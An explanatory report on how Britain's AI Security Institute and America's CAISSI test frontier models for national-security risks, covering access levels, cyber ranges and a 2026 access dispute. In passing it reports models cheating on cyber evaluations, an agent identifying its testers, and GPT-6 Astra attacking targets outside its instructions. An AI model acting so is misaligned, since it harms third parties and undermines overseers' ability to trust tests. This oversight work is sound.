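# Governments and frontier AI in national security: managing the risks with developers, using the models for defence, and keeping public trust

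## What frontier models change for national security, and what governments can do about it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. General-purpose means that the same model can write text and computer code, answer scientific questions and, when connected to software tools, work through long tasks on a computer. The frontier moves as models improve, so today's frontier model may no longer be one next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines frontier models as those no more than one year behind the best performance on a broad set of tests.

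Nearly all of these models come from private companies, known as developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whereas the first nuclear weapons came from state laboratories. A state that wants to know what a frontier model can do therefore has to ask a developer or pay for access like any other customer. It has reason to ask because the relevant skills are dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and harm. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it or help a criminal break in.

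### The dangers that governments test for

Governments test mainly for cyber attack, for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and for agents that act outside their instructions.

Many cyber attacks exploit a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker misuse software, before the owner has installed the patch that fixes it. Finding such flaws takes scarce expertise, and a model that has it can work on many targets at once. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups' work without much changing their goals. OpenAI's own safety rules set an extreme threshold, called Critical, which a model crosses if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Attackers already use less capable AI. According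 to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though the number of reports also rises when victims start looking for signs of AI.

For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, what matters is uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with a model than with other available help. A model that repeats a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook, but one that works out why a laboratory procedure failed may give a lot, even if every fact it uses is public. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison, for instance between people who have the model and people who have only books and a search engine. It also requires testers who know which steps are hard, and some of that knowledge is secret.

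An agent, a model that acts through tools and chooses each step based on the last, can do damage without a malicious user. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a system that permanently deletes critical files, and they also include cases where people cannot monitor or correct a system, or where it resists correction. Testing for this requires reading the whole record of what an agent did. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher cited in HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, pointed out that earlier methods checked only the outcome, such as whether an agent had booked a flight, and so missed errors along the way.

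### What developers hold and what the state holds

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and remove its protections. Developers have the weights and the computing power, and they employ most of the people who understand both. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses an outside regulator as its typical example of an investigator who can see only a model's inputs and outputs. To see more, an investigator needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

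That cooperation is often voluntary. In September 2026, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might not give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, founded in 2023, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. By December, AISI had nonetheless published results on a new OpenAI model. Such access can change with the relationship between the developer and the government. A software executive interviewed by IT Pro wanted Britain to make transparency a condition of operating there. That would replace voluntary cooperation with a legal requirement, but a developer could stay out of Britain if it didn't need the market.

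The state holds secret intelligence about hostile groups and the secret knowledge of weapon design that a tester needs to recognise a dangerous answer. It has legal powers to order, forbid and punish. It is also responsible for essential services such as power, water and hospitals, no matter who built the model used to attack them. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years and blamed the country's exposure partly on years of cheap technology. Agreements with developers do not repair old equipment in places such as waterworks.

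Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire the staff and do the work themselves. Governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and the models change faster than public bodies usually do. These doubts support Brundage and colleagues' own proposal, which is to use private auditors under public supervision, but the staffing problem is real whichever remedy one prefers.

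Bargaining with developers also works only for a limited time. Some companies publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that the finding does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models made in spring 2026. If the gap holds, restricting a closed model gives defenders only months before open models match it on cyber tasks.

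### Five kinds of government action

A government can test a model, restrict it, require information by law, use the model itself, or direct it to defenders.

Testing means measuring what a model can do or how well its protections hold. Britain's AISI does this, for example by testing models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for safely trying out attack and defence. Restriction means limiting who may have a model or where it may run. In 2026, for example, a US export-control order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline. Testing informs such orders, and without good tests a government would be imposing a certain loss on users based on a guess about the danger.

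Laws can also require companies to report what they know. According to IT Pro, Britain's planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of services such as health, energy and water report serious attacks against them within 24 hours. The European Union can also demand information from model developers.

Governments use the models too. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the British science department and the NCSC, describes how their joint coordination centre was trying out frontier models in the government's own cyber defence. It did so partly because tests in artificial environments give only a limited picture of how a model performs in real ones.

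Directing a model to defenders gives the people who protect systems a head start over those who attack them. The US defence research agency DARPA offered prizes in its AI Cyber Challenge for AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. Early access for trusted partners applies the same idea by giving selected organisations a powerful model before, or instead of, the general public. Directing models to defenders is the most direct answer to dual-use, but it requires an awkward choice about who counts as a defender.

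### How far inside a tester can see

The conclusions a tester can justify depend on how much access the developer gives. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. The table lists the main steps in plain terms.

| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude | What stays unknown |
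|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product that any customer gets, with its protections on | What an ordinary user could obtain on the day of the test | Whether the model cannot do a task or only refuses |
| Reduced safeguards | A version without trained refusals or filters, ideally before release | At least how much the model can do | Abilities that the tester's methods failed to bring out |
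| Internal information | Details of training data, the developer's own results, settings, staff interviews | Whether the developer's claims fit its evidence, and where to look harder | Whether the developer has disclosed everything |
| Weights | The model's internal workings, with freedom to retrain it | The best available estimate of hidden abilities | How the company behaves and how the finished product is set up |

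The step from the public interface to a model with reduced safeguards matters most for national security, because testers using the public interface cannot tell whether the model is refusing to answer or unable to. Even with reduced safeguards, a tester who can only ask questions depends on luck. If a model gives a dangerous correct answer in 3% of attempts, a tester who asks twenty times has a 54% chance of never seeing it (0.97^20). Some intermediate arrangements, known as grey-box access, show the tester the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, from which the tester can estimate the 3% without having to see the answer. Letting testers retrain the model goes further, by imitating what a thief would do with stolen weights.

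Developers have reasons to limit outside testers' access to their models. According to Charnock and colleagues, a model's output probabilities can reveal its size and design to a competitor, and a dishonest tester could use a model without safeguards to commit crimes. They think developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, access logs, and work on the developer's premises. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a compromise called de facto white-box access, in which testers can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy its weights.

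Few testers get close to the deepest of these levels. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that most outside testers still had only question-and-answer access, with the British and American government institutes and two non-profit groups among the few exceptions. Testers also complained that models changed halfway through a test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had about one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They say that in three weeks or less, testers usually cannot design new methods or repeat failed runs, so they find the obvious problems.

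### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while a safeguard test measures whether someone can get harmful help from the model despite its safeguards. These safeguards include trained refusals, monitoring, account checks and classifiers (separate programs that label a conversation as harmful or harmless). News reports often present the two kinds of results side by side, and readers easily confuse them.

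AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave them one goal, to take control of the network's research section. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

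Several conditions made the task easier than a real break-in. The network had automatic protection but no human defenders, one important Windows security feature was off, and a faulty router setting let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC, who warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. However, larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve the models' results, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The comparison between models is more reliable than any forecast about real networks, because all three faced the same range.

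To judge what a criminal with an ordinary account could get from Astra, a company needs a different kind of figure, such as OpenAI's own refusal rates. When OpenAI tested its models against its collection of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting help that the safeguards should prevent, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. That is a large improvement, but Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI has other safeguards in addition to refusals, such as monitoring. But it chose and marked the test itself, and an average over a fixed collection is a poor guide to what a patient attacker could get by repeatedly trying new wording. When investigators from the US Congress's audit office tried this covertly on four public chatbots, they got usable attack information from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI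 Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

A government needs to know both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, because the safeguards can fail all at once while the capability stays. A thief who steals the weights can run the model without the company's filters. Staff and trusted partners may also use it with fewer safeguards than the public does. However, a model with weak safeguards but little dangerous capability may be embarrassing without being a security problem.

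### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on an institution, and trustworthiness is whether the institution deserves that trust. People may trust a careless agency or distrust a careful one. Surveys can measure trust, which an institution can raise with good publicity, but they cannot show whether a testing body is competent or a developer keeps its promises.

Outsiders need evidence to judge trustworthiness, and much of the evidence in this field is secret for good reasons. A full account of how testers got weapons advice out of a model would help others do the same. Companies protect trade secrets, and intelligence agencies protect sources. Under US Executive Order 14409, even the level of cyber capability that makes a model a "covered frontier model" is classified. Brundage and colleagues conclude that publishing more cannot by itself produce well-founded trust,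 because many details should stay confidential and require expertise to interpret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a response to the order, objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

Secrecy also hides failures, and outsiders cannot tell when it is doing so. HeadTopics reported in November 2026 that CAISSI, the US government's model-testing centre, had stopped publishing its assessments while it lacked a permanent head and its staff reported informally to the White House. The silence could have meant that the centre had found nothing, had found something too dangerous to publish, or had stopped testing.

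One partial remedy is to let an independent expert read the material withheld from the public. Brundage and colleagues describe how METR, a non-profit that tests models, saw the unredacted version of an Anthropic safety document and could then say publicly whether the deletions were reasonable. The public then has to trust METR, which depends on developers for its access. Brundage and colleagues also admit that the audits feasible in early 2026 could catch honest mistakes better than deliberate deception. Ruling out deception would require years inside a company and tools that did not yet exist.

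## Britain's AI Security Institute: testing models from inside government

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety, to test the most advanced models and tell ministers what those models can do. AISI is not a regulator, so it cannot order a company to stop a release, and it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

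### Staff, money and a change of name

In mid-2026 AISI had a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 researchers in May 2024. It also had priority use of publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. The equivalent US centre gets about one-eighth as much money, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026). In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, nearly twice its earlier annual budget (*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, The Straits Times).

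*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that AISI has hired well even though it pays less than the companies it tests. Many of its senior people came from those companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. These people know how developers work and whom to call, but they are also judging former colleagues and perhaps future employers. In September 2026 Leung became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

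AISI has close links with GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in mid-2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. By the end of November AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. AISI measures what models can do, and the NCSC turns the results into advice for businesses. In April 2026, for example, AISI found that a model could break into weakly protected networks and pointed organisations to the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme, which covers basics such as installing updates and controlling who can log in. The public does not know how much secret intelligence GCHQ gives AISI's testers.

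AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that under the new name it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyber attacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Its later publications partly reflect that change. AISI wrote about criminal misuse in July 2025, about AI-generated child sexual abuse material that December, and later about fraud. But it also continued to study how chatbots inform voters, how they persuade people, why they flatter them, and whether models behave as intended.

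### How a model reaches the testers

Under voluntary agreements, developers give AISI a model before they release it. This pre-deployment testing began by February 2024. Later that year, AISI and its US counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI extended its research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft in May 2026.

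The developer decides which version of a model to send AISI, when to send it and which safeguards to leave on. The choice of version can matter a great deal, because developers save many copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. In spring 2026, AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and got clearly different results.

### "The Last Ones", step by step

AISI's best-known test is a cyber range called "The Last Ones". It simulates a company's computer network, in which the model must try to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a 32-step attack grouped into nine milestones.

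The testers give the model its goal and a connection to the network, so it does not have to get in from outside. They run it as an agent with tools including Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard security-testing programs.

The model begins with reconnaissance, finding out what machines are on the network and what they run. It then has to exploit a weakness in one of them and look for passwords or other credentials, which it can use to log in to further machines (lateral movement). Some steps require reverse engineering, or taking a program apart to learn how it works. The model has to keep gaining new access until it reaches the database and can copy the data out. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

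The range is hard because the chain of steps is long. A model may need a password many steps after finding it, and can get stuck if it loses track of the password or misidentifies its purpose. The testers therefore allow up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per attempt. When the record of the work grows too long for the model to process at once, the software condenses the earlier part. Testers count milestones reached as well as complete successes, which distinguishes a model that fails at the database from one that never leaves the first machine.

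### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

No model had completed the range until April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of its 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On a separate set of short hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level ones, none of which any model had solved before April 2025.

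In May AISI published results for the newer checkpoint, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had completed it before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI had already tested GPT-5.5 in the spring and concluded that hacking skills were increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and independent work. If so, a developer can't avoid them simply by leaving hacking out of its training plans.

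Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split their nine combined successes with a gap of at least three about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower is stronger evidence that the newer checkpoint was better, because the earlier one had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network before reaching the industrial controls. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* adds that Anthropic gave the stronger version to selected partners, while some public comparisons used the early one, which was close to GPT-5.5. As a result, people who disagreed about "Mythos Preview" were sometimes discussing different versions.

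Neither of AISI's reports on Mythos Preview states which safeguards were on. The results show that the model could and would carry out the attack in AISI's set-up, but not whether an ordinary customer could have got the same help. There is a similar doubt about the OpenAI model, which AISI's text calls GPT-5.5 but the chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* labels GPT-5.5-Cyber.

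The simulation was also easier to attack than a well-run company network. It had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. For this reason, AISI's later test range, Zero Energy, has automatic protections.

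Other features of the test make it underestimate what an attacker could do. Models' results were still improving when they reached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker with more money could expect better results. An attacker can also make several attempts. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^5), though on a real network the first failure may alert the defenders.

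AISI's other work gives two more reasons for caution. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached an answer before counting it. In April an AI agent in a closed test environment identified AISI by name, despite countermeasures, and worked out who one of its human operators was. A model that can tell who is testing it might behave differently elsewhere.

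### From single tests to trends

A government planning its defences needs to know how quickly models are improving as well as what the latest one can do. *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025) was AISI's first public analysis of trends, published in December 2025 and based on tests since November 2023. By late November 2026 AISI had not listed a second edition. It had instead published updates as separate articles, which show how quickly its estimates went out of date.

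AISI's main measure of progress in cyber is the time horizon. Testers rate each task by how long a human expert would take to do it, then find the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time, usually 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. A longer horizon means the model can work alone on longer tasks, though models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete some that people find hard.

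In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Leaving out any single model changes the estimate of 4.7 months only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's data on software tasks imply a similar figure of 4.2 months. But AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Those tasks therefore cannot show the limit of what the model can do, and AISI needs longer and harder ones to measure the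 newest models.

To keep results comparable over the years, AISI also limits each attempt in this series to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on the cyber range. The results therefore understate what the models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

### GPT-6 Astra and attacks that nobody requested

The tests described above measured what models can do when told to attack. In September 2026, AISI reported on whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would attack targets its instructions did not include. AISI tested for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a victim by tampering with software or a supplier the victim relies on. In simulations, Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

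A simulation cannot show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but the trend is worrying because a more capable agent that also ignores its limits more often can do more damage. AISI had seen this risk first-hand in July, when agents in one of its own tests acted against real people and organisations.

### What AISI publishes and what it keeps back

AISI publishes research papers, much of its software, and summaries of many model tests. Non-profit testers in other countries use its tools, and anyone can download Inspect, its program for running evaluations. Its research includes work on protections, and in October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well, but that further training could undo the effect.

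Other findings go only to developers and officials. AISI tests the internal systems that companies use to monitor their models, and it has published only early lessons from that work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests. Publishing the full list would help attackers until the developers had fixed the vulnerabilities.

AISI says its access lets it support companies' safety decisions, but its published accounts do not identify a release that a company delayed or cancelled because of an AISI finding. AISI may still have influenced releases, since a developer can quietly fix a weakness before launch, but taxpayers have little public evidence with which to check.

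AISI's effect on ministers is easier to see. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they called this highly uncertain. They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and set out principles for an international agreement that included independent checks on AI development.

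### The access dispute of autumn 2026

AISI's dependence on American companies became a public problem in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, the latest version of its Mythos model. Business Standard reported that Anthropic gave no explanation. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* later reported on a letter from that month in which AISI said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. If so, Anthropic had not singled out the British testers.

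On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Kelly says the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior US official defended the request on the ground that the companies were American, and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had been testing American models before release for more than two years, so either US authorities had always reviewed them first or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

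A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made, but the government played down its effect and said AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies. AISI could still test whatever the companies sold to the public. It stood to lose time to test models before release, when a developer can still fix a problem, and access to versions with fewer safeguards.

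The dispute was short. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The *Telegraph* credited his lobbying for the reversal. Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

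Narayan's announcement did not prove that AISI had regained everything it had lost, because his only example of a model under test was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI published results on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by December, which are better evidence, at least for OpenAI. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

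### Whether testers need legal powers

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the dispute exposed a weakness in how AISI works, because its value depends on early access, which depends on goodwill. They want AISI to prove its worth beyond its relationships with frontier developers. Some of its work already does so, since it can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, as it and its US counterpart did with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

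AISI's independence is also a concern, because a tester that can lose its access has a reason to be lenient with the company that grants it. AISI's publications offer some evidence against this. Its September finding on Astra was unflattering to OpenAI, and AISI published it only days after the news of the White House request. But outsiders cannot know what AISI decided not to publish.

AISI presents its closeness to developers as a strength. It says collaboration gives it models before release and "privileged access to their development approaches", so it can advise companies while they are still making decisions. This argument is serious because a company forced by law to cooperate may hand over the required model on the last permitted day and answer no further questions. Much of what helps a tester, such as conversations with engineers or a second checkpoint, is difficult to write into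 law.

Members of Parliament have proposed keeping that relationship and adding legal compulsion. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee listed the lack of legal powers to access models among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards. Developers had told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but they used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them.

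The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could demand independent checks of developers' claims, pause risky training and delay or forbid a release. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. AISI would then not have to punish the companies whose cooperation it needs, but developers might speak less freely to testers whose findings could reach a regulator.

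Legal powers would not have settled the September dispute by themselves. The White House had made the request, so a British law would have forced OpenAI and Anthropic to choose between obeying it and doing what the White House asked. Britain could have threatened to keep their products off its market, though its own users would have lost access to them, but it could not have compelled the US government to agree. A legal duty would help most when a developer is reluctant but no other government objects.

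The government had not adopted the committee's plan by 30 November. That day Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The government also planned to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is about protecting essential services and would not give AISI a right to test models.

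## America's testing centre and its voluntary agreements with developers

AISI's American counterpart is an office of roughly 30 people in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and then, by October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence in general, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), so the latest name did not mean the centre had begun testing a different kind of model.

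The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards for industry. Like AISI, the centre cannot order a company to change or withhold a model.

### From safety to security and competition

The institute's work included national security early on. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the institute's leaders in April 2024, she put Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, in charge of evaluating models for national-security concerns (Cooper, 2024, *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*). The institute was also supposed to advance the science of AI safety with academics and civil society groups.

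That broader task lost support when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Within a month his administration was planning to include the institute in mass dismissals of probationary staff, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). In June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, took "safety" out of the institute's name and said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's new duties, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, were to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and study how foreign models were spreading.

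Lutnick also wanted the centre to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) objects that the centre had become industry's main point of contact and dropped its duty to work with academia and civil society. She says this narrowing began under Biden, when NIST turned a proposed working group on society and technology into one on safety and security.

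The centre's measurements reflect an interest in competition. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, tested a Chinese model on the usual hacking, programming and mathematics tasks. It also counted the model's downloads, which after a month were only 10% of what the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had reached, and scored how often its answers matched Chinese Communist Party talking points (about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English). The download and talking-point figures help a government follow a rival's industry, but they have little to do with whether a model can break into a network.

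### What the agreements allow

The centre gets unreleased American models through voluntary agreements. The first two, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

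NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the arrangement, under which the centre may test a model before and after its public release. Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they don't always do so.

The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, because a weapons scientist cannot type a secret design question into a company's ordinary servers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says in Gold's *'It feels like early COVID'*, a CNN report from August 2026, that only the government can properly measure whether a model contains classified information and might leak it.

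NIST's staff are mostly specialists in measurement, so the centre gets other expertise through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Experts from several agencies sit on the taskforce and can take part in evaluations and comment on them.

NIST announced these powers but not their terms. The public does not know how many days before a release the testers get a model, which version they get, or when a developer may refuse. It also does not know whether the centre needs a company's consent to publish, what happens if a test uncovers a serious danger, or what the renegotiation changed for OpenAI and Anthropic. The missing terms matter because no law supplies them. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by Transformer in July 2026, points out that neither the developers nor the rest of the government has any legal duty to listen to the centre. The Associated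 Press contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards.

Companies may still feel some pressure to sign. The analyst Nick Patience, quoted in the trade publication CIO Dive, describes the agreements as "political insurance" for businesses that buy AI and want federal contracts. The protection is limited, since Anthropic had an agreement when the Pentagon formally designated it a security risk in March 2026.

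### One evaluation, step by step

In July 2026 the centre and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the centre and AISI could run, so they used only two.

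In the first, ExploitBench, the tester gives the model a known vulnerability and asks it to build a working attack. The 41 tasks are all based on recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Each task has a series of stages. The model first has to reach the faulty code and crash the program, then read and change memory it should not be able to touch, then take control of the order in which the program runs its instructions. At the final stage, it can run any code it chooses on the victim's machine.

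Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the highest level, whereas the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. That gap is too large to be due to chance. But every task concerns the same piece of software, so the result may not apply to flaws in office equipment, for example.

The second test was The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had averaged 16 steps on the same test with the same token limit, so Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind on this test. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

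The testers then placed Kimi K3 on a common scale with other models, using a method based on item response theory. The theory comes from school examinations, and the method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of a given difficulty, a model 400 points above it should solve about 91% of them. Kimi K3's place on the scale is less certain than the other models' because it is based only on ExploitBench.

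For defenders, the safeguards may matter more than any of the scores. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but the testers had to switch off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. A criminal might therefore get more help from the weaker Chinese model than from a stronger American one that refuses.

A reader with enough skill and computing power could check part of this by running ExploitBench, which is public, on Kimi K3 once the weights are available. The figures for The Last Ones are harder to check, because an outsider would need access to AISI's range. Ordinary customers cannot reproduce the comparison with American models, because they cannot switch off those models' safeguards.

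### More than 40 evaluations, few of them public

In its May announcement, NIST said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It has published at least four model evaluations since the centre became CAISI, all four of Chinese models.

| Published | Models | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
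| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
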